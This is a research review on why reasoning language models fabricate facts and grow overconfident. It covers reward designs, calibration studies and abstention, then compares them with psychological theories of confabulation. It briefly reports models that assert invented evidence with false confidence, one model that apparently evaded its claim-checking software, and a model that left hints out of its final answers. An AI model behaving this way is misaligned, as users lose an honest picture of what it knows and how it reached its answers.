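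As a safeguard, developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, but in this experiment the penalty lowered the average score on QuALITY by only about half a point.

The multiple-choice test has several limits, some of which Atmakuru and Goyal discuss. A model that chooses a false claim from a list might not write it unprompted. The list also usually lacked the correct answer. In a check of 200 questions based on TriviaQA, only 39 included it, so most questions measured which false option the model preferred. In those 39, though, the model's correct choices fell from 27 to 15 during training, while its choices of the false claim rose from 8 to 14.

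In another version of the test, the researchers replaced one of the options with "None of the above". The rate at which the models chose it fell by 7.23 percentage points after the update, from about 29.5% to 22.3%. Atmakuru and Goyal call this a loss of abstention, but a model that picks "None of the above" is asserting that every listed option is false, which isn't quite the same as saying "I don't know". A separate measurement, which didn't depend on a list of options, tracked the probability that the model gave to the false claim itself, given the original question. That probability jumped after the update and stayed higher.

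The control group came from questions that the models never trained on, so it doesn't show what happened to false claims in failed attempts at the training questions. GRPO should have made those claims less likely. The experiment therefore shows that models learn specific false claims that happen to appear in rewarded attempts, but not that training increases the total number of false claims they treat as true.

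Longer reasoning could make this problem worse by adding more false claims for training to reinforce. In the traces behind these results, GPT-4.1-mini labeled between 27% and 55% of sentences as containing a false claim, depending on the model and the questions. But Atmakuru and Goyal didn't train the same model with shorter traces, so the effect of length is unknown.

### Changing the reward for the answer

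One remedy is to keep judging only the answer but judge it more carefully. *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, the work by Chen and colleagues at Meta on long answers, uses this reward:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × W

Here *T* is the number of factual claims in the answer and *F* is the number that a web search supports. *W* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much the reward depends on detail and overall quality.

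Training with only the first term, which rewards precision, raised precision from 45.0% to 69.7%, but the judge preferred the new answers only 43.5% of the time. Adding the term for detail raised precision further, to 74.5%, and lowered the judge's preference to 36.9%, because the model filled its answers with true but less relevant statements. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes wrote that it had few details about him, then listed facts about immigration law.

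Rewarding both precision and the judge's verdict gave the best balance. Precision was 68.1% with this reward, and the judge preferred the new answers 54.4% of the time. Unsupported claims per answer fell from 22.1 to 10.8. The reasoning traces and answers both grew much longer early in training.

This reward doesn't cover the trace, which can still contain false claims that don't appear in the answer. The original software took about two minutes to check one answer, which was too slow for training. A faster version took under five seconds but needed 32 high-end processors, in addition to the 40 used for training. No human checked the final results, and the model may have learned some of the checking software's quirks.

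Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, also judge only the answer, but compare reasoned answers with direct ones. They had observed that reasoning can make a correct answer wrong. On TriviaQA, turning on thinking corrected 11.74% of Qwen3-8B's answers and made another 7.50% wrong. One model correctly said that Australia administers Christmas Island, but said the United Kingdom after reasoning. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because a model's answers can also vary between runs in the same mode.

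The method puts six reasoned attempts and two direct ones in the same GRPO group. Suppose two of the reasoned attempts and both direct ones are right. If the group held only the six reasoned attempts, each right one would have an advantage of +1.41 and each wrong one −0.71. In the mixed group, these become +1 and −1, so the average advantage of the reasoned attempts falls from 0 to about −0.33.

After this training, average accuracy on six tests rose from 22.8% to 25.5% for Qwen3-4B and from 27.6% to 29.6% for Qwen3-8B. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions raised it by half a percentage point or less. It's less clear why the method works. In theory, lowering the advantage of every reasoned attempt at a question by the same amount shouldn't change what the model learns on average. The benefit may come from questions on which all the reasoned attempts fail. The model learns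 nothing from these under ordinary GRPO, but a group that also includes direct attempts still produces an update if one of them succeeds.

Most of the work is in choosing the training questions. Random questions gave almost no improvement, so the researchers had to run each model in both modes and keep the questions on which the modes' results clearly differed. The reward gives −1 to any response that isn't correct, so it still penalizes an abstention as much as a false answer. The results cover only accuracy, so they don't show whether the models fabricated less.

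### Rewarding the claims in the trace

Li and Ng's method also scores each sentence of the reasoning. A verification model compares the sentence with Wikipedia passages supplied for the question. The sentence scores +1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither, as with phrases like "Wait". The method adds the average of these scores to the reward for the answer.

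The method then makes contradicted sentences less likely even when they appear in a successful attempt, and supported sentences more likely even when they appear in a failed one. This addresses the problem in the Everest example.

Li and Ng trained small models on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 35.7% to 75.5%. Much of the mathematics gain probably came from reinforcement learning in general, but the method also beat ordinary GRPO on the same training data. Its responses were more factual than those from ordinary GRPO and about as long.

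The main drawback is that every factual training question needs a set of relevant passages, and the verifier has to check every sentence of every attempt. A true statement gets no reward if the passages don't mention it. More factual data didn't always help. When trained on 8,000 factual questions instead of 2,000, the model did worse at mathematics and no better at recognizing hallucinations.

Chemistry allows a cleaner test because software can check many claims exactly. If a model writes that a molecule contains a carboxylic acid, a program can look for that group of atoms in the structure. Li, Ren and colleagues counted a claim as fabricated if the group was missing from the input, the model's answer and any reference answer. They measured the share of fabricated claims at four stages of one model's development.

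| Stage of training | Fabricated claims |
|---|---|
| Original general-purpose model | 34.7% |
| After fine-tuning on chemistry | 22.1% |
| After reinforcement with rewards for answers only | 22.6% |
| After further reinforcement with rewards for claims | 4.3% |

Outcome rewards neither caused the fabrications nor removed them, as one would expect given that false claims were about equally common in this model's right and wrong attempts. When the model generated a molecule from a description, the correlation between fabrication and correctness was below 0.02, and about 31% of its exactly correct answers included at least one fabricated claim. In one case it gave the right molecule after mentioning nitrogen atoms that the molecule doesn't contain.

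The claims also had little effect on the answers. In one comparison, replacing the name of a chemical group with a wrong one made 5.1% of correct answers incorrect when the change was in the trace, and 41.3% when it was in the question. Rewarding correct answers can hardly teach a model to avoid false claims if those claims rarely affect the answers.

In the last stage, the model earned the reward for a correct answer only if its trace contained no fabricated claims. It also earned some reward for claims that the software could verify, so it couldn't score well just by making fewer claims. The share of fabricated claims fell by about four fifths, while the reasoning stayed about as long and performance on the chemistry tasks didn't get worse. This suggests that long reasoning can avoid a high fabrication rate, at least for these claims.

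The training took a modest 106 hours of processor time on 80,000 examples, but it relied on software that can check claims exactly, and few subjects have anything similar. The researchers trained only one model, once, and used the same software to train and score it. That software recognizes a fixed list of chemical terms, so the model could have lowered its score partly by wording false claims in ways the software missed. The share of traces containing the complete answer rose from 14% to 22%. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned to write down its answer early and then describe it, which would make its claims accurate without improving its reasoning.

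These claims also concern molecules that the model can examine in the question or its own answer. By contrast, a claim about when someone won a prize depends on recall, and checking it requires an outside source. Checking a long trace with dozens of such claims quickly becomes a lot of work.

Atmakuru and Goyal point out that it is also hard to decide how a reward should treat claims that a model takes back. The trace about Mount Everest is arguably accurate as a whole, because the model corrects every mistake in it. A reward that penalized each false sentence could discourage the model from proposing ideas and rejecting them, a habit that is useful in mathematics. But Atmakuru and Goyal's results suggest that the model would still memorize retracted claims if the reward ignored them.

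## Whether confidence grows faster than accuracy

Rewards that favor guessing can make a model answer more often without making it more confident that its answers are right. Several teams have therefore measured confidence directly. Some concluded that longer reasoning makes models overconfident, while others concluded that reasoning makes their confidence more accurate. They measured confidence in different ways, which explains part of the disagreement.

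### Reading confidence and scoring it

Researchers can measure a model's confidence in four ways, the simplest of which is to ask it for a percentage. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models reported an average confidence of 88% in their preferred answers. But stated percentages are crude. In the same work, 91.4% of the figures from non-reasoning models were multiples of 5, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models. A model in *Reasoning Shift* (2026) usually chose 98 or 99 on a scale from 0 to 99, so its stated confidence could hardly increase.

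It also matters whether the model is asked for its confidence before or after reasoning. *CALIBER* (2026) treats confidence before reasoning as an estimate of the chance that the model can solve the question, and confidence afterwards as an estimate of the chance that one particular answer is right. A rise from the first to the second therefore isn't necessarily overconfidence.

Researchers can also judge confidence from wording. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) uses a second language model to score an answer's decisiveness from 0 to 1, with special attention to hedges.

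The other two measures are token probabilities and agreement between samples. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the probability of the whole answer is 0.72.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement by asking each question 50 times, grouping the answers by meaning, and counting how often the most common one appeared. "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer.

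The usual score for calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It is 95% confident in 60 of them, of which 45 are right, and 65% confident in the other 40, of which 24 are right. The accuracy in the two bins is 75% and 60%, so:

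ECE = 0.6 × |0.75 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.65| = 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14

A perfectly calibrated model has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0. But ECE can improve even if a model's confidence never changes. If a model is always 90% confident, its ECE falls from 0.40 to 0.20 when its accuracy rises from 50% to 70%. A model that is right half the time and always 50% confident has an ECE of 0, yet its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. To measure how well confidence separates the two, researchers often add AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

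### From "maybe" to "fairly sure"

The best-known example of confidence growing during reasoning is gpt-oss-20b's answer about John Mylopoulos's fellowship. At high reasoning effort, the trace moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", supported only by sources the model could not consult. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the psychological term for favoring evidence that fits an existing belief.

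One trace can't show how common this is, so Zhao and colleagues also measured where the final wrong answer first appeared in gpt-oss-20b's traces. On SimpleQA, this was 45.7% of the way through at low reasoning effort and 17.2% at high effort. On FRAMES, the figures were 68.2% and 26.3%. The longer traces also repeated the wrong answer more often. They take this as further evidence that the model settles on a guess and then justifies it.

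The positions are weaker evidence than they appear because they are percentages of traces with very different lengths. On SimpleQA, the model's traces were more than eight times longer at high effort. Suppose the wrong answer first appears at token 91 of a 200-token low-effort trace. If it appeared at the same token in a 1,600-token trace, its position would fall to about 6%. The reported 17.2% corresponds to token 275 of the longer trace, so the wrong answer probably appeared about three times as many tokens into the trace at high effort.

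This calculation is rough because it uses averages, and traces that ended in wrong answers may have grown by a different amount. But the wrong answer would come earlier in tokens only if those traces had grown by less than about 2.7 times. The two averages also cover different questions, since most of the new errors at high effort were on questions the model had declined at low effort.

The longer traces leave much more room for confirmation bias. In the example, 109 tokens follow the first mention of the wrong answer at low effort and 1,325 at high effort. But more text would allow more repetition even without that bias. The analysis also covers only wrong answers. If right answers appear just as early and recur just as often, the pattern may be how the model checks any candidate answer.

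A model can also mention an answer before settling on it. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracks a model's confidence in its eventual answer after each sentence of reasoning. In most traces, confidence jumped at a single sentence, and the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the next largest. For gpt-oss-20b, the jump came 43–68% of the way through the reasoning. The tests included mathematics problems, so the model may settle sooner on questions of recall. Even so, a first mention at 17.2% could easily come well before it commits.

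A better experiment would ask the same questions at both effort levels and record how many tokens into the trace each answer first appears, whether right or wrong. Researchers would also stop each trace at several points to measure confidence, and replace the invented support with neutral text of the same length. If invented support makes the model more confident, replacing it should lower confidence in the wrong answer. If the answer appears relatively early only because the traces are longer, replacing the support should make little difference.

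Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested part of this question on models that answer questions about images. They scored how well token probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, from 0 for random ranking to 1 for perfect ranking. For one model, the score was 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 with it. When they masked every mention of the final answer in the reasoning trace and measured the answer's probability again, the score rose to 0.475. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210.

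Reasoning raised token probabilities for both right and wrong answers and made those probabilities worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Most of that decline came from the answer already appearing in the reasoning trace. The experiment masked the answer but left any made-up evidence in place, so it shows the effect of repeating the answer but doesn't test the effect of made-up evidence.

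Welch and colleagues also found that longer traces were associated with lower confidence, so they argue that length isn't the cause. But they compared traces across different questions, and models tend to write more when a question is hard.

Other measures of confidence gave better results. When the team asked models whether their answers were correct, reasoning did not generally raise their confidence. For the model above, ranking answers by agreement among ten samples worked better with reasoning than without it on three of the four tests.

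### Why the calibration studies disagree

Three papers whose designs have little in common seem to contradict each other. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models are better calibrated than non-reasoning ones. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) both found that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident.

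| | Models | Comparison | Confidence in what | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters | Reasoning models against related non-reasoning models | The model's own answer | Better calibration in 33 of 36 comparisons |
| Mei and colleagues | o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Low, medium and high effort | The model's own answer | ECE fell on hard science questions and rose on SimpleQA |
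| Lacombe and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens | Published statements, as rated by experts | Overestimate of experts' confidence grew from 6% to 21.3% |

Yoon and colleagues told both reasoning and non-reasoning models to reason step by step, so they mainly compared two styles of reasoning. The reasoning models wrote longer traces, in which they more often considered alternatives and backtracked. Each model chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". On the trivia test TriviaQA, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.129 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.042 for a reasoning model built from it, although their accuracy was nearly the same. On a harder set of factual questions, ECE was 0.297 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.195 for the reasoning model.

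The count of 33 may be slightly off. The published figures for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3-32B with thinking on, are identical on every test, so one set is probably a copying error. This also makes the best-controlled comparison uncertain, because Qwen3 is the only model tested both with and without thinking.

Their other experiments give more evidence about why the reasoning models did better. When they stopped traces at each tenth of their length, the reasoning models were generally better calibrated at later points. In one trace, a model answering "Cleisthenes" became surer when it recalled that he had created a council of 500, less sure when it considered Pericles, and surer again after ruling him out. They then edited the traces of one reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and had it answer again.

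| Trace given to the model | Accuracy on TriviaQA | ECE on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 |
| Hedging words removed | 72.6% | 0.109 |
| Alternatives and backtracking removed | 73.1% | 0.161 |
| No trace | 69.7% | 0.150 |

Without the alternatives, only the reasoning that supported the final answer remained, and calibration was about as bad as with no reasoning. This fits the Mylopoulos example, where the later part of the trace mostly argued for 2005. The result suggests that calibration depends more on the content of the reasoning than on its length. When Yoon and colleagues forced models to keep thinking by adding "Wait", calibration didn't reliably improve.

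Mei and colleagues come closest to testing length itself, because they varied the effort level of the same models. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% between low and high effort, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly, and ECE rose by much more. Higher accuracy alone may explain some of the fall in ECE on GPQA, since an overconfident model's ECE falls when it gets more answers right.

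One analysis covered only questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. Accuracy on these is zero, so the expected calibration error (ECE) equals the model's average confidence. From low to high effort, it rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This is the clearest evidence that confidence can grow when accuracy does not, although the increases are modest and come from two models released in early 2025.

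Mei and colleagues also gave each trace to a fresh copy of the model and asked how likely the answer was to be right. With a neutral request, average calibration became slightly worse. When told to look for flaws, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 became better calibrated, especially on SimpleQA, but Claude became more overconfident, and the share of its ratings between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. Reading a trace can evidently raise a model's confidence in an answer it didn't produce in that session, though the effect depends on how the request is worded.

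Lacombe and colleagues tested a different ability. Their model read statements from climate reports and guessed whether scientists had given each one low, medium, high or very high confidence. "Overconfidence" here means guessing a higher label than the scientists chose. A model could do this while very unsure of its guess. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) nevertheless cites the result as showing that extended reasoning worsens confidence calibration.

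Longer reasoning didn't have a steady effect in that experiment either. Accuracy rose from 41.7% without thinking to 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum. The overestimate of 21.3% came at 384 tokens. Zhao and colleagues found with other questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash often can't finish reasoning within a few hundred tokens, so interrupted reasoning may explain part of the decline.

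These studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Reasoning that weighs alternatives can improve calibration, but higher effort can also make a model too sure of facts it still can't recall. Question difficulty probably matters too. The models Yoon and colleagues tested got roughly 45–82% of the factual questions right, while SimpleQA's writers chose questions that earlier models tended to get wrong.

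Reasoning can also make a model underconfident. In more than 650 tests, Nakkiran and colleagues found that models with only pretraining were usually well calibrated when they answered directly. They propose that pretraining corrects confidence errors that a model can easily detect. If a model gave its most common answers 70% of the time but they were right only 60% of the time, it could predict text better by giving them less often. To make that correction, it has to be able to predict beforehand which answers it is likely to give, which it usually can't do when it must first work through a mathematics problem.

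As the theory predicts, models were poorly calibrated in mathematics when they reasoned step by step. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a weak plurality among the 50 samples, so the pretrained models were underconfident. Models with further training were also underconfident on these problems but overconfident on harder ones.

The 2026 evidence on reasoning length and calibration is weaker. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that long reasoning locks a model into its first guess and inflates its confidence. They tested this at several reasoning budgets on only one small model, with 47 trick questions. They report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 25 percentage points at every budget, but also that expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.104 to 0.015 as the budget grew.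 These results can't both be true of the same answers, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

### Whether doubt reaches the final answer

A model can express doubt while reasoning and then answer as if it had none. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions that lack a proper answer, such as how much medicine to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram when the user doesn't mention the dog's weight. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the chat models they were built from.

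The team then had a small language model judge the reasoning traces as well as the final answers. The traces contained more expressions of uncertainty, but the models still gave definite answers. Some of this doubt was probably habit, because counting it as abstention also flagged more questions that the models should have answered, particularly for s1.1, a model trained to write "Wait" and criticize itself. As s1.1's reasoning budget grew from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose, but its abstention rate stayed flat on one set of mathematics questions and fell on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

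*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have some internal signal of whether a problem can be solved but often fail to abstain when it can't. In both cases, the doubt is mostly about the question, and a problem with the question may be easier to recognize than a gap in the model's own memory.

Final answers also omit other information that appears in the reasoning trace. In *Lie to Me* (2026), gpt-oss-120b acknowledged hints it had received in 93.0% of its reasoning traces and in none of its final answers. This result concerns hints rather than doubts, but it shows that a user who reads only the answer may learn little of what the trace contains.

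Asking for a confidence level may preserve some of the doubt. When Yoon and colleagues removed phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" from the reasoning traces, the model became overconfident, so those phrases had evidently been lowering its stated confidence. But its confidence levels distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than before, with AUROC rising from 0.782 to 0.837 on TriviaQA. Almost all of the levels were now either 95% or 65%, and the answers at 65% were mostly wrong.

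## Theories of confabulation as a failure to monitor memory

People, too, can state falsehoods with complete confidence and no intention to deceive. Psychologists call this confabulation, and many explain it as a failure of both memory and checking. They think everyone's memory regularly produces errors, but healthy people reject most of them before speaking or acting. Other researchers think a confabulating patient's memories are distorted before any check could happen, and some doubt that the brain has such a check.

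### What confabulating patients do

*Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist who was in hospital after an artery in her brain burst. She believed she worked there and repeatedly left therapy sessions to see her patients. The paper also describes a young lawyer with inflammation of the brain who searched desperately for her files because she thought she was due in court. Nothing around either woman supported these beliefs, but both kept acting on them.

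Some patients invent explanations when someone points out a contradiction. *Stranger than Fiction* discusses Henry, a man with frontal brain damage who correctly said he had four children but claimed he had been married for four months, when he had been married for 30 years. When asked how he could have four children after four months of marriage, he said they were adopted, which was also false. Psychologists call the adoption claim a secondary confabulation because it defends an earlier one.

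Most confabulations are much harder to spot. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, compare two patients' accounts of how they fell ill. One said that a sore throat had kept her home from school and that her mother had called the doctor. The other described a bad headache, vomiting and trouble keeping her eyes open. Both stories sound plausible, but the first patient was 67 and long past school age, so her account was a confabulation. In one set of patients they review, under 5% of confabulations were bizarre or fantastic. Most were habits and routines that the patients mistook for particular events.

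Clinicians usually divide confabulations into provoked ones, which answer a direct question, and spontaneous ones, which need no prompt. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces the distinction back to Bonhoeffer, who in 1901 separated dreamlike stories from "confabulations of embarrassment" that cover a gap in memory. Schnider prefers four categories:

- **Intrusions:** wrong items that a patient produces in a memory test.
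- **Momentary confabulations:** false statements in conversation, usually in reply to a question. These are the most commonly reported kind.
- **Fantastic confabulations:** stories that defy plausibility, mostly in severe confusion, dementia or psychosis.
- **Behaviourally spontaneous confabulations:** false beliefs that patients act on, as the psychiatrist and the lawyer did. These patients are also amnesic and disoriented.

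The classic cause of confabulation is Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that mostly affects malnourished heavy drinkers. Other causes include head injury, encephalitis and a burst aneurysm of the anterior communicating artery, which lies near the underside of the frontal lobes. According to Schnider, every patient with a well-defined lesion who acted on confabulations had damage to the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eye sockets, or to an area directly connected with it. Dalla Barba and La Corte count more than 20 damaged areas across confabulating patients and conclude that no single site is responsible. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because Schnider counts only one form of confabulation and includes connected areas.

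Frontal damage doesn't always lead to confabulation. Schnider notes that only a minority of people with the typical orbitofrontal lesion stay confused about reality for long. Psychiatric Times' *Confabulation* describes a "dual-lesion" hypothesis, under which confabulation requires both frontal damage and amnesia. This would make sense if poor memory produces false candidates and poor monitoring fails to reject them.

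### Three accounts of the check

The main monitoring theories disagree about what the brain checks.

| Theory | What memory produces | What the check compares | Result of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source monitoring | A thought with more or less sensory detail and context | Its features with those typical of events seen, heard about or imagined | An imagined event passes for a real one |
| Strategic retrieval | Whatever the cue brings up most easily | The candidate with the aim of the search and with other knowledge | The first idea feels right and the person accepts it |
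| Reality filter | A familiar memory from any period | The memory with the present situation | An old habit or plan seems current, and the person acts on it |

#### Source monitoring

Source monitoring means judging where a thought or memory came from. The encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* gives the example of wondering whether you took your medicine or only thought about taking it.

Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed in 1981 that people use a memory's qualities to infer whether it came from a real or imagined event, because memories aren't labelled with their source. Memories of real events tend to have more sensory detail and more information about time and place, while those of imagined events tend to have more traces of the mental work that produced them. For example, someone who remembers the bitter taste of a pill probably took it. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in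 *Source Monitoring*, extended this idea to sources of memory in general, and used it to explain errors in eyewitness testimony and how fiction can influence people's beliefs about facts.

Most of these judgments are quick, but people can also reason more slowly about a memory's source, for example by remembering that the bottle was empty that day. The check can fail because a vividly imagined event may have as much detail as a real one, or because a person may accept a memory on too little evidence. It can also fail under time pressure, because people can recognize something slightly sooner than they can tell whether they saw it or imagined it.

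The theory explains why confabulating patients are sincere. If an invented event has the qualities of a memory, the person has no reason to doubt it. But poor source monitoring isn't enough to cause confabulation. In 1997, Johnson and two colleagues found that a confabulating patient was no worse at telling real from imagined events than patients with frontal damage who didn't confabulate.

A failure to monitor memory may not be necessary for confabulation either. *Awareness and confabulation* (Shanks, McGeown and colleagues) describes a retired businessman of 74 who told stories of fantastic exploits and magical powers, but whose memory for the sources of words was normal. The test may have missed the relevant problem, however, because remembering where a word came from is very different from judging whether you have magical powers.

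#### Strategic retrieval and the feeling of rightness

A second group of theories focuses on an earlier stage, the search for a memory. Schacter and colleagues (1998) point out in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Constructive Memory* that a cue can match many stored experiences besides the one a person wants. People therefore often begin by forming a more precise description of what they are looking for. If the description is poor, they recall something from a different episode.

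Burgess and Shallice (1996) based their model of memory retrieval on healthy volunteers' recollections of recent everyday events. In the model, one control process describes the memory to look for, a second checks whether what comes back fits the request and the rest of the recollection, and a third does the general reasoning needed when something doesn't fit. If someone asks where you spent last New Year's Eve, you might think of a party in your old flat, remember that you moved out two years ago, reject that memory and search again. A patient who can't do the checking or the reasoning would answer by describing the party.

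Morris Moscovitch similarly distinguishes associative retrieval, in which a cue brings up a memory automatically, from strategic retrieval, which takes effort. Orbitofrontal damage impairs strategic retrieval, so the patient accepts the first idea that comes to mind.

Later work by Moscovitch, Asaf Gilboa and their colleagues in Toronto divides monitoring into two stages. An early, unconscious stage assesses whether a memory is relevant and produces a "feeling of rightness". Later, the person can deliberately verify the memory. A fault in the early stage could explain why patients are so confident, since someone who already feels sure of a memory has little reason to verify it. Henry's adoption story may be an example. He could reason well enough to see that four months was too short a time to have four children, but he changed the facts about the children and kept the mistaken date.

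Some evidence from patients with brain damage supports this account. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018) reviews a study that recorded sixteen events in patients' lives and later asked about them. Patients with damage around the hippocampus, a brain structure essential for remembering events, recalled fewer events than healthy people and gave much less detail. Patients with prefrontal damage recalled only slightly fewer events and gave normal detail about those they retrieved, but didn't organize them spontaneously. They evidently still had the memories but searched them poorly. Other studies found that such patients couldn't describe long events in detail, so retrieval may not be their only problem.

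The failure of control may also extend beyond memory. According to The Psychologist, a British magazine, Zannino's team studied M.L., a confabulating patient who added new features when she copied a simple line drawing and gave the origins of words when asked for their definitions. The team concluded that confabulation isn't inherently a problem of memory retrieval. They think control can fail at a higher level, where a person chooses which mental process a task requires.

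#### The reality filter

Schnider's theory concerns a narrower question: does a memory relate to what is happening now? He and his colleagues test this with pictures.

1. A person sees a long series of pictures, some of which appear more than once, and says for each whether it has already appeared in the series. In this first run, any picture that looks familiar must be a repeat.
2. After a break, the person sees the same pictures in a new order. The instruction is again to report only repeats within the current run.
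3. Every picture now looks familiar, so familiarity is no longer a useful guide. The critical pictures are those appearing for the first time in the second run.

Healthy people find this easy. In a version of the task reported in *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Liverani, Manuel and colleagues, 2016), 19 volunteers judged 96–97% of the critical pictures correctly. Amnesic patients who don't confabulate perform about as well in the second run as in the first. But patients who act on their confabulations mistakenly report many more repeats in the second run, even after a break of 30 to 60 minutes, while healthy people usually get only about a minute. Patients who made more of these errors were more disoriented, and those who regained the ability to do the task stopped confabulating.

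Recordings of the brain's electrical activity suggest that the filter works early. In healthy people, the brain responds differently to the critical pictures than to all the others after 200–300 milliseconds, but it distinguishes new from repeated pictures in the first run only after 400–600 milliseconds. Schnider infers that the brain determines whether a memory belongs to the present before the person recognizes what the memory is. If he is right, patients can't correct the error by trying harder, because the false memory already seems current when they become aware of it.

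Schnider thinks the filter developed from extinction, the ability to stop expecting a reward that no longer comes. Monkeys with damage to the same part of the orbitofrontal cortex have a specific difficulty with extinction. The psychiatrist kept expecting to find the patients she was looking for, even though she never did. In a related test, amnesic patients had to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. Those who confused reality learned the rule as well as the others but had more trouble switching when it changed.

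Evidence about dopamine, which is involved in signalling rewards, also fits this theory. Healthy volunteers falsely reported more repeats after taking a drug that the brain converts into dopamine than after taking one that blocks dopamine.

Dalla Barba and La Corte doubt that anyone could verify a memory such as "Last night I had dinner at the restaurant" in a third of a second. They also object that the task covers minutes, while patients confabulate about events from years ago. The first objection applies only to a filter that checks the facts of a memory, and Schnider claims only that his filter marks the memory as current or not current. The second is harder to answer, because the brain may not use the same process to detect that a picture from an hour ago and a job from ten years ago are out of date.

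Schnider acknowledges other limits of the task. It can fail to detect the problem in patients who remember nothing from the first run. It predicts confusion best when researchers compare patients with equally severe amnesia, and it sometimes predicted little when they selected patients by cause of damage instead. It also isn't a general test for confabulation. *Forms of confabulation* (2012) examined all four forms in 29 amnesic patients, and Schnider reports that only a fairly small proportion of those with momentary confabulations had a faulty filter. Shanks and colleagues' businessman also performed normally on a task of this type.

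The filter and the Toronto group's early check are probably different processes. Gilboa and colleagues found confabulating patients who failed both Schnider's task and one that required telling very similar items apart, but Schnider's group recorded electrical signals of opposite polarity for the two tasks in healthy people. A patient could therefore lose either process or both.

### Explanations that don't rely on a failed check

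#### A disturbed sense of time

In Dalla Barba's theory, confabulation can occur without any failure of checking. He argues that the brain's records of events contain no information about when the events happened, or even about whether the records are memories. A capacity he calls temporal consciousness turns some of these records into experiences of a personal past, present or future. It normally works on the fragile records of single events. If those are lost or inaccessible, it works on the more stable records of repeated events, and the patient experiences a habit as something that happened once. For example, a man who has been in hospital for weeks may say, when asked about yesterday, that he went to work and had dinner at home as usual.

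This explains why most confabulations are ordinary, and why they concern the present and future as well as the past. For example, one patient tried to leave his room to buy clothes because he believed a taxi was waiting. The idea also has some experimental support. When patients studied some items once and others four times, those who confabulated tended to judge that they had seen the repeated items only once. Amnesic patients who didn't confabulate did not make this error.

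Dalla Barba and La Corte locate temporal consciousness in the hippocampus and predict that nobody whose hippocampus has been completely destroyed on both sides will confabulate. Schnider counters that even very extensive hippocampal damage does not protect against confabulation. Dalla Barba and La Corte reply that none of the known cases had documented, complete destruction on both sides. The prediction is testable, though few patients have such complete damage.

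They also criticize monitoring theories in general, arguing that to sort true memories from false ones, the frontal lobes would have to act like a small person inside the head who already knows which are which. This is a fair complaint about any theory that doesn't explain how memories are checked, but the better-developed theories describe a check that doesn't depend on already knowing the truth. In source monitoring, the check uses imperfect clues such as vividness, and in Schnider's theory it uses a signal that also occurs in animals when an expected reward fails to arrive. Schnider considers a disturbed sense of time entirely compatible with his filter.

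#### Motivation

Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues noticed that confabulations often make a patient's situation sound better than it is, and proposed that patients' wishes influence which false memories they accept. Fotopoulou (2005) calls these false memories "motivated memories" in *Confabulation*. Dalla Barba and La Corte accept that this happens in some cases but point to other confabulations that are unpleasant.

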